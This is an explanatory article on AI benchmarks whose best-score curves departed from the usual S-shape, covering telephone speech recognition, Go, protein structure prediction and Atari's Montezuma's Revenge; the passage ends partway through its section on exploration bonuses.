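# AI benchmarks whose scores did not follow the usual S-shaped curve

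## The usual S-shaped curve and the ways scores depart from it

An AI benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. It lets researchers compare systems that different groups built years apart. The best score so far, plotted against the date, usually forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again close to the top.

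Some benchmarks have not followed this pattern. On the hardest Atari video games used to test AI, the best programs scored close to zero for years and then did well fairly suddenly. On the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the best scores rose slowly from 2019 and then jumped in 2024. In speech recognition, the board game Go and the prediction of protein structures, scores stalled partway up or climbed in separate stages. A sudden rise may come from a better method, from the way the test awards credit, or from a change of rules between results, and the chart alone does not show which.

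### Benchmarks, scores and best-score curves

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric, adopted by a research community as its common basis for comparing methods. The metric summarizes successes and failures on individual outputs as a single score, most often the percentage of items that a system gets right.

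A best-score curve plots, for each date, the highest score that anyone has reported up to then. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) calls it the SOTA curve, for "state of the art", and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls it the frontier envelope. By construction, the curve never falls, and it rises in a step whenever someone publishes a new record. It leaves out every system that fell short of the record. Publication habits therefore affect its shape. If a laboratory holds its work back for a year, the curve shows one tall step instead of the dozen small ones that monthly releases would have produced.

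### How steady progress produces an S

The S does not require the systems themselves to speed up and then slow down. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a one-line model that makes this plain, and they fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Without the subscripts, the formula is score = σ(α(C − D)). When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope reflects how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a system that can do one of them can do most of the others, so α is large and the score rises steeply over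 a small range of capability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Now take α = 1 and let capability rise in equal steps of two units.

| C − D | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same gain in capability raises the score by 10 points near the bottom of the curve, 38 points just below the middle, another 38 just above it, and 10 near the top.

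Scores follow an S over time only if capability also rises at a fairly even rate, which it roughly has. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, on data that begin in 2023. When they searched for a break in the trend, they found one in spring 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the underlying data, puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year on a rescaled version of the index. The first reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, appeared at that time. Models without this training have advanced by 6 points a year.

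On the usual S-shaped curve, a score rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/α units of capability. At 0.55 units a year, that takes eight years for a benchmark with α = 1 and two years for one with α = 4. A fast climb is therefore not anomalous in itself, because steady progress will produce one on a test whose tasks are all of similar difficulty.

Models of different ability can get the same score at the flat ends of the curve. As Epoch AI points out in its plain-language account of the method, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. A good model and a superb one can likewise both score 100%. In practice, the floor is often above 0% and the ceiling below 100%, because guessing on four-option questions yields 25% and errors in the answer key can hold even a perfect system below 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of benchmark saturation, concludes that a flat top often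 means only that the test can no longer separate the leading models, so it doesn't prove that they have mastered the task.

The logistic curve is a convenient approximation, but it isn't the only curve that fits. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well. Krakauer fitted several curves to the best scores on five well-known tests, with seven to ten data points each. A logistic curve fitted best for MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), but a straight line did better on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. Most of the margins were small. A curve that is slightly too straight or lopsided is therefore only a minor exception.

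### What counts as a departure

A plateau is a long period in which the best score hardly moves. A jump is a rise over a large part of the scale in much less time than the plateau before it lasted. One departure from the S-shaped curve is a long plateau at the floor followed by a jump. Another is a midway stall, which is a plateau between floor and ceiling. A third is a staged rise, in which plateaus separate two or more climbs. A midway stall becomes a staged rise if the score starts climbing again, so which of the two a benchmark shows may depend only on the date.

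The airspeed record, an example from outside AI, rose in stages. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the rise to three or four generations of technology, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Each improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it.

A floor followed by a jump is the easiest departure to see by mistake, because any S-shaped curve looks like one if the data stop just as the curve gets steep. New benchmarks are especially prone to this. Ho and colleagues warn that most results on them lie on the flat part of the curve, so their model probably overestimates how hard these tests are. A long floor is also weak evidence of a departure. With α = 1, a rise in C − D from −12 to −6 increases the expected score from almost zero to 0.25%. On a hundred-question test, the most likely score is zero throughout that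 rise, which would take about eleven years of steady progress at 0.55 units a year.

The pace of the rise is more informative. On a single logistic curve with steady progress, scores take a little under twice as long to climb from 10% to 90% as from 1% to 10%. If the lower climb took a year, the upper one should take almost two, or about eleven months if the pace of progress doubled in between. If the upper climb took only six weeks, a single logistic curve cannot explain it.

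Midway stalls are easier to judge because a logistic curve is steepest in the middle. With α = 1 and the pace above, a score near 50% should rise by about 14 points a year. If the best score climbs quickly to 50% and then stays there for five years while systems keep improving on other tests, no choice of α and D fits. The main way to misjudge a stall is to overlook a ceiling below 100%. If the answer key has enough errors, a score that stops at 85% may have reached the top of its curve.

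Forecasters can just as easily announce a plateau too soon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) examined the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR had found exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same data, and its turning point, after which growth slows, fell in June 2025, which had already passed. They also proposed that overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for base language models and a later one for reasoning. They said the data could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released did not follow the predicted flattening.

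### The candidate explanations and how to check them

The formula helps to sort the possible causes of a departure from the S-shaped curve. A new method raises C. The test's design determines D, α and the scoring rule. A change of measurement replaces one benchmark with another partway along the chart, so the points before and after it do not belong on the same curve.

A test that gives credit only for a wholly correct answer can produce a sudden jump in scores, because it doesn't register progress on parts of the answer. To check whether the scoring rule caused a jump, researchers can re-score the same answers with partial credit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) applied this check to arithmetic problems and models of the GPT-3 family. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly as the models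 got larger. When scored by how many tokens (pieces of text) separated each answer from the correct one, the same outputs improved smoothly.

Partial-credit scoring does not always remove a jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) applied partial-credit metrics to three text-writing tasks from the large BIG-Bench collection, and the jump remained under every metric. The mix of questions may be part of the reason such jumps survive. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew larger, scores on hard questions at first fell, perhaps because the models chose plausible wrong answers, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled, so the total stayed flat until both rose. A finer-grained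 score did not remove the sharp rise on MMLU, and the opposing trends appeared only when the questions were sorted by difficulty. All three of these studies plot scores against the size of models or the computing power used to train them, not against time, so they show that a test can produce a jump but not that any particular jump in a best-score curve arose that way.

The natural way to check whether a new method caused a jump in scores is to see whether scores on other tests changed at the same date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress around the arrival of reasoning models. Progress sped up on Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but a single straight line fit the fourth measure, which Epoch built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2. This is decent evidence for a method with wide but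 uneven effects, although the general and mathematics indexes share some tests and so do not independently confirm each other. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the change, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. A technique built for one game will raise only that game's score, so a jump on a single test does not rule out a new method.

When the way a benchmark is measured changes, older systems need to be rerun under the new rules. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software projects. It changed the harness, which is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use, and the limits on how much text the model could process. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores improved significantly when it re-evaluated key models. Its default chart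 now leaves out the older results. If Epoch had joined the old and new scores in one line, the effect of the upgrade would have looked like progress in the models.

A second example is METR's (2026) January revision, which enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to different software. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, and METR attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Statistical corrections can also change a curve after it is published. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

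Reruns are not always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and partly because the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the harness. Researchers often cannot remeasure the early part of a curve, where a long floor would be.

A fourth possible explanation, unrelated to the test or the systems, is that few people were trying. Ott and colleagues list a lack of research interest among the causes of a stall, along with a lack of technical progress and a ceiling already reached. Results that set no record, which a best-score curve leaves out, can help distinguish these causes. Dozens of failed attempts during a flat stretch suggest a hard problem, while a lack of attempts suggests neglect, in which case the jump at the end may only mark when somebody competent took an interest. Empty stretches are common. Nearly half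 of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from fewer than three dates.

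## Speech recognition, Go and protein structure: stalls and stages before 2021

Telephone speech transcription, the board game Go and protein structure prediction are older tests with long records, which most benchmarks lack. Scores in all three stalled, then climbed again after the arrival of deep neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple units that learn the strengths of their connections from data. Crediting these networks with ending the stall is mostly right for Go and proteins. It is too simple for telephone speech, because the stall began when the official contest ended and the first deep networks probably did not set a record.

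### Telephone speech and its error score

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls from the early 1990s in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. A system has to write down what they said, and researchers score it by word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a human reference transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). With N words in the reference,

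WER = (S + D + I) / N

Most later papers use the calls from an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in March 2000. Cambridge University had the best system of any single team. NIST (2000) lists the system's errors across two sets of calls as 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions, a total of 25.4%. Cambridge's error rate was 19.3% on the Switchboard calls alone. The other set, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives and is much harder.

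Switchboard is scored word by word, so small improvements change the score. All-or-nothing scoring therefore cannot explain any irregularity in its curve. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the Cambridge system would have failed on 64.9% of its utterances, because each of those contained at least one mistake.

| Date | System | Word error rate on the Switchboard calls of 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3% |
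| 2011 | Microsoft, first deep networks | 16.1% |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

The logistic formula converts these figures into capability if accuracy is taken as 100% minus the error rate. With a slope of 1, capability rose by about 0.02 units a year from 2000 to 2011 and 0.21 units a year from 2011 to 2017. Another slope would change both numbers but not their ratio, so progress on this test sped up about tenfold. Progress had also been fast before 2000, so the rise looks clearly staged. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) put the error rate of a good recogniser in 1995 at 43%, though on an earlier set of calls.

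### A plateau that began when the contest ended

The table leaves out an important result from 2004, when IBM won the official evaluation with an error rate of 15.2% on a different, harder set of calls called RT-04. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) tested the same networks on both sets, and one had an error rate of 11.0% on RT-04 and 8.0% on the 2000 calls. At that ratio, IBM's 2004 system would have scored about 11% on the 2000 calls. The true figure may be higher, because most speakers in the 2000 test also appear in the training data, and neural networks may benefit more from familiar voices than older systems did. But if RT-04 was at least as hard for the older systems too, the 2004 system would have scored 15.2% or lower on the 2000 calls, which is better than the first deep networks did seven years later.

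So the plateau probably ran from 2004 to about 2014, not from 2000 to 2011. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page, the official contest last included telephone speech in October 2004, and its rounds from 2005 to 2009 were about meetings. Speech researchers kept working, but they no longer had an official contest on telephone speech, so at least part of the plateau may reflect a lack of attempts.

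### How deep networks replaced mixture models

A speech recogniser of the 2000s cut sound into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. A hidden Markov model represented each speech sound as a short chain of states, and the program looked for the sequence of words whose states best fitted the slices. It measured how well a slice fitted a state with a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that each curve covers only a small part of the data, so a mixture uses its parameters inefficiently and gains little from looking at neighbouring slices.

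In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft kept the chains of states and replaced only the mixtures. Their network took eleven slices at a time and gave a probability for each of 9,304 states. Hinton and colleagues break the gain into steps, with every model trained on the same 309 hours of calls. The mixture model had an error rate of 23.6% on the test calls from 2000. A network with one hidden layer, given a single slice, did worse, at 26.0%. Adding five slices on either side lowered that to 22.4%, and spreading the same number of connections over seven layers lowered it to 17.1%. Two further refinements brought it to 16.1%.

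That cut of about a third is the figure people remember. But it comes from comparing networks with mixture models when both had the same training data and made a single pass over the audio. An older-style system with nearly seven times as much data and several passes had already reached an error rate of 17.1%.

Results on other speech tasks from the same period are a better check, and deep networks improved those too. Hinton and colleagues report that deep networks lowered the error rate on Google's voice input by 23% compared with the best mixture-based system. The error rate fell from 52.3% to 47.6% on YouTube videos and from 18.8% to 17.5% on broadcast news. The gains were uneven, but a quirk of Switchboard cannot explain them, because they came on tests with different speakers, recording conditions and scoring histories.

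More data did not end the plateau. Most of the 2,000 hours of calls that later systems trained on came out in 2004 and 2005, and mixture models had already used them. Computing power is harder to separate from the method, because a good part of what was new in 2011 was having enough of it to make an old idea work. Researchers had tried networks with one hidden layer some two decades earlier, when neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms could cope with many layers and large amounts of data. By 2012, graphics processors had made training 10 to 100 times faster. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, by Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, adds that the special way of setting the initial weights, which triggered the breakthrough, later proved unnecessary when there was plenty of labelled data.

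After that the error rate fell through many separate improvements. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured several of them on one type of network. Increasing the training data from 300 to 2,000 hours of calls lowered the network's error rate from 10.0% to 8.6%. Better language models, which estimate how likely a sequence of words is, lowered it to 6.6%, and combining the network with others brought it to the final 5.8%.

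### The dispute over human accuracy

In 2015 IBM's researchers expected machines to match people on Switchboard within a decade, and Microsoft announced the following year that its system had done so. To measure human accuracy, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues added the test calls to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript. The professionals had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. Before that, researchers had usually quoted an error rate of 4% for humans, which came from a "personal communication" with no supporting data.

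IBM then repeated the measurement more carefully. Three transcribers worked independently after learning the conventions of the reference transcripts, and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's new system came close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but was far behind on CallHome, at 10.3%. Saon, Kurata and colleagues suspected that Switchboard scores overstated how well the machines performed, because 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data.

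Stolcke and Droppo (2017) replied for Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, comparing the 36 familiar speakers with the four new ones. The machine's error rate was 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the new ones. The human transcribers, who had trained on neither group, showed almost the same gap (6.0% and 7.7%), so the four new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. But four people are too few to rule out a modest effect of familiarity. Stolcke and Droppo granted that IBM had measured the human error rate more thoroughly, but pointed out that one could always add more transcribers or let them confer, so there is no obvious place to stop. Context also mattered, since IBM's transcribers apparently heard whole CallHome conversations while Microsoft's got isolated snippets.

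Five months after IBM's paper, Xiong, Wu and colleagues reported 5.1% in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017), matching IBM's best human. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gives 4.3% as the best published result and lowers the record to 2.3% by correcting the reference transcripts and changing the scoring. Nearly half of the remaining error thus depended on the transcripts and scoring rules, so the flattening after 2017 is at least partly an ordinary ceiling. That ceiling applies only to one narrow kind of speech. Awni Hannun objected in his essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) that recognisers worked for some people most of the time, and the CallHome results support him.

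### Go: the climb after 2006 and the slowdown

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. There is no answer key, so a program's score comes from its results against other players. The usual scale is the Elo rating, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. This fraction is a logistic function of d, but the rating itself has no upper limit. Handicaps, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones on the board, give a second measure of strength. Each stone is worth roughly one amateur rank.

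Until 2006 most Go programs relied on handwritten rules and played like weak amateurs. That year Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a widely used rule for steering such a search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round it walks down the tree, choosing at every branch the move with the highest value of

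w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w the number of those tries that ended in a win, N the number of visits to the position, and c a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that it has hardly tried. When the program reaches a position outside the tree, it adds it, plays the game out quickly with more or less random moves, and records the result along the whole path. After thousands of rounds it plays the move it has tried most often.

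This removes the need to write a formula for judging who is ahead, which had proved very hard in Go.

| Date | Program | Beaten professional | Handicap stones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | 4 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 0 |
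| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 0 |

The programs gained five stones in under four years and then none for at least two. Exhibition games are few and their results are noisy, so a difference of one stone could be luck, but a gain of four stones between 2014 and 2016 is too large to be explained that way.

### What AlphaGo added

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for earlier programs. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. They used games of this kind to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given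 position.

In the search described above, AlphaGo replaces the blind preference for untried moves with the policy network's probabilities, so it spends its time on the few moves a good player would consider. At the end of each path, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, instead of relying on near-random play alone to judge the position.

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and a version spread over many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. The other programs were too weak for the 99.8% win rate to show how much stronger AlphaGo was. The ratings from Silver and colleagues are more useful, with Crazy Stone at 1,929, single-machine AlphaGo at 2,890 and the version that played Fan Hui at 3,140.

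In tests with parts removed, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,077 without the policy network, and 1,457 without either, which was below Crazy Stone's rating. So nearly all of the jump came from the two networks, and neither was enough alone.

The hardware used during play explains only part of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, but it rated only 250 points higher than the version on a single machine with eight graphics processors. With just one graphics processor, AlphaGo still rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone. Hardware mattered more in training, because the networks took weeks to train on 50 graphics processors, which few of the earlier programmers could have paid for.

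AlphaGo also had a larger team. Its paper has twenty authors, while Crazy Stone, Zen and the open-source program Pachi were each largely the work of one or two people. The jump in the best score looks more abrupt than the progress behind it. Late in 2014 two groups had already published networks that predicted expert moves, and one of these beat the older program GNU Go in 97% of games without using search. It was no stronger than the best search programs, so it did not raise the best score. DeepMind published none of the versions between that network and AlphaGo.

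### Protein structure: a new test every two years

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Since 1994, CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested how well researchers can predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. According to CASP's *13th Community Wide Experiment* page, participants submit models every two years for proteins whose experimental structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the models with those structures. This prevents anyone from training on the answers, but it also means that each round has new targets, which may be easier or harder than the last ones.

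The main score is the global distance test, GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and counts the percentage of residues that end up within a given distance of their true place. It does this for 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and takes the average:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 20% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 40% within 2, 65% within 4 and 85% within 8, the score is 52.5. A model with the right overall shape but inaccurate details therefore gets substantial credit.

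When a similar protein has a known structure, predictors can use it as a template. Free modelling, the hardest category, covers targets with no usable template. The best group's median score in this category stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 58.9 in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, scored 87.0 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all targets was 92.4, and CASP's organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. A single logistic curve with steady progress does not fit free-modelling scores that stayed near 40 for a decade and then rose by about 47 points in four years.

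### Progress that the GDT score missed

The plateau hid some progress in predicting which residues touch in the folded protein. These residues tend to mutate together over evolution, because a change in one often needs a matching change in the other. A program can therefore guess which pairs are in contact by comparing the sequences of many related proteins. Assessors score these guesses separately, by counting how many of the L/5 most confident are right for a protein of L residues. On free-modelling targets the best group had about 27% right in 2014. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*, by Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues, gives 47% for 2016 and more than 70% for 2018.

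The accuracy of contact prediction had thus nearly doubled before the 2018 jump in GDT. GDT probably lagged because a folding program needs a certain number of correct contacts before it can find the right overall shape. The scoring rule does not explain the delay, since GDT gives partial credit. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the 2018 round, described two "consecutive huge transformations" in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, counting 2016 as one of them.

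The first AlphaFold extended this approach. Its network predicted the probability of each possible distance between every pair of residues, rather than only whether they touched. A separate procedure then turned these predictions into a kind of energy and adjusted the chain to minimize it. Other groups had similar ideas, and the two runners-up in 2018, which also used deep learning, scored 52.5 and 52.4. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) describes the progress in that round as dramatic for the field as a whole.

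AlphaFold 2 was a different program that dropped the separate folding step. One part of the network passes information back and forth between the related sequences and a table of residue pairs, using each to correct the other. A second part places the residues directly in space, and the network feeds its result back in several times to refine it. Training adjusts all the stages together to reduce errors in the final structure, whereas the 2018 network learned only to predict distances and angles.

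### Whether easier targets, data or effort could explain the jumps

Easier targets could explain part of the rise in 2018, when several groups improved together, but they cannot explain the rise in 2020. That year, AlphaFold 2 had a typical backbone error of about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method on the same proteins.

The methods work well only for proteins with enough known relatives, so the enormous growth of sequence databases in the 2010s helps to explain why the whole field improved. It does not explain why one entrant got ahead of the rest, because every group could use those databases. The number of competitors also changed little. Nearly 100 groups took part in 2016, and Abriata and Dal Peraro counted 107 in 2018. The difference was that one of them was now a well-funded company team with a lot of computing power.

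In 2021, David Baker's university group used DeepMind's outline of its approach to build RoseTTAFold, a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with much less computing power. This suggests that AlphaFold 2's accuracy came partly from its design and not only from DeepMind's spending.

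## Atari games stuck near zero, 2013 to 2017

Some video games give far less partial credit than the GDT score does for proteins. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game set in a labyrinth of trap-filled rooms, the player has to get most of the way through the first room before scoring any points. Up to 2015, leading programs that learned to play Atari games averaged close to zero on it while doing well on dozens of other games. In 2016, a program that computed an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations averaged more than 3,000 points.

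### The Arcade Learning Environment and DQN

The games were made for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned them into a benchmark in *The Arcade Learning Environment* by building software around an emulator of the console. The software passes each screen to a program, which returns one of 18 joystick actions. The program's reward at each step is usually the change in the game score.

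This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody tells it which action is right. It begins with more or less random moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward.

DeepMind published its deep Q-network (DQN) in 2013 and a fuller version in 2015. The neural network takes the last four screens as input and estimates how much reward will follow each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, a rule called ε-greedy exploration.

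*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) reports that DeepMind's DQN reached 75% of a human player's score in most games. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, according to the thesis *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017). Liang and colleagues objected that DeepMind had reported only one training run per game, but later results show that the zero was not bad luck. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) lists averages of 0.02 and 0.00 for DQN under two versions of the rules, and 0.06 and 0.17 for a newer learning method called A3C.

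### The route to the first key

The first reward in the game is a golden key. To get it, the character has to climb down a ladder, jump to a hanging rope, cross to the right side of the room, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. The character loses a life by touching the skull or walking off a platform. The key is worth 100 points, and the door it opens is worth another 300.

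Suppose, for illustration, that the route had 12 steps and that random play had a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. Random play would then complete all 12 about once in a trillion tries. At five seconds a try, that would take about 160,000 years.

The real game is more forgiving, because many wrong moves do no harm. A character can dither on a ladder and still reach the bottom. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as a product of five chances:

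p(key) = p(ladder 1) × p(rope) × p(ladder 2) × p(skull) × p(ladder 3)

Random actions reportedly produce a reward about once every half a million steps. If a step lasts four frames, as it does for DQN, that is about nine hours of play. The chance of reaching the key is the product of five chances, so halving each of them makes reaching it 32 times less likely. Researchers use the term "hard exploration" for tasks like this, in which random trial and error almost never reaches a reward.

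### Why a missing reward stops the learning

DQN's learning rule is easiest to see without the neural network. After taking action a in situation s, the agent receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects its estimate Q:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. If every reward is 0 and the estimates start at 0, the bracketed term is always 0, so the estimates never change and all 18 actions keep the same estimated value in every state.

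Deaths don't help the agent learn either. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, point out that losing a life does not lower the score. The agent gets the same zero reward for stepping off a ledge as for stepping onto a ladder.

A program like DQN could have found the key by chance. Its 200 million frames are 50 million decisions, and at Salimans and Chen's rate, an agent that played randomly the whole time would reach the key about a hundred times. But DQN cuts back its random moves over roughly the first million frames, in which it would reach the key once or twice at most. After that it mostly follows estimates that contain almost no information about where the key is. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) trained A3C on the game for more than 200 million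 frames, and the resulting agent scored 0 and tended to die almost at once.

One program with ε-greedy exploration did score above zero. Sasikumar used a much simpler learner than DQN, a weighted sum of screen features that Liang and colleagues had designed by hand, and it averaged 399.5 points after 100 million frames. DQN's zero was therefore probably due in part to how badly it learned from a rare success. The simpler learner learned to fetch the key reliably but then stopped improving, because the next reward also required a long series of exact moves. On the rare occasions when it left the first room in training, it went left and died in the laser beams there.

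### How far the game's design predicted the floor

In 2012, before DQN existed, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues tested several simple learners on 55 games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best of them averaged 10.7 points and random play averaged 0.3, equivalent to collecting one 100-point key in about 330 games. They also tried the tree search of Kocsis and Szepesvári, which Go programs were using at the time. The search used the emulator as a perfect simulator to try out moves before making them. It had the best score on 45 of the 55 games but scored 0.0 on Montezuma's Revenge. It looked at most 300 frames ahead, or five seconds, too short a time to reach the key. They concluded that the game seemed to need planning far beyond what general methods could then do.

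Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues later sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore and how often they give rewards.

| Group | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, played as intended | ε-greedy exploration is enough for a high score | Boxing, Centipede |
| Easy, through an exploit | ε-greedy exploration finds a way to score without pursuing the game's stated aim | Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest |
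| Hard, dense reward | ε-greedy exploration is not enough, but points come often | Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert |
| Hard, sparse reward | ε-greedy exploration is not enough, and points are rare | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

The split between easy and hard games is partly circular as a prediction, because it depends on whether ε-greedy exploration works. How often a game gives points depends only on its design, but this predicts the failures only roughly. In Freeway, a chicken scores only after crossing a busy road, yet DQN averaged about 30 points. The crossing is long but needs little skill, and in tests from 2012 an agent that held the joystick in one position for the entire game scored 21. Of the ten games on which DQN failed to beat random play by at least 50%, only Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! were in the sparse-reward group.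 Several of the others, such as Tennis and Ice Hockey, are sports games, where exploration may not have been the main problem. Montezuma's Revenge stood out because its rewards were rare and reaching them required precise moves along a long, deadly route.

### Pseudo-counts: a reward for unfamiliar screens

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that an agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the classic version, the bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in that situation. This works in small artificial worlds, but in an Atari game almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by a few pixels, so nearly every screen counts as new and gets the same bonus.

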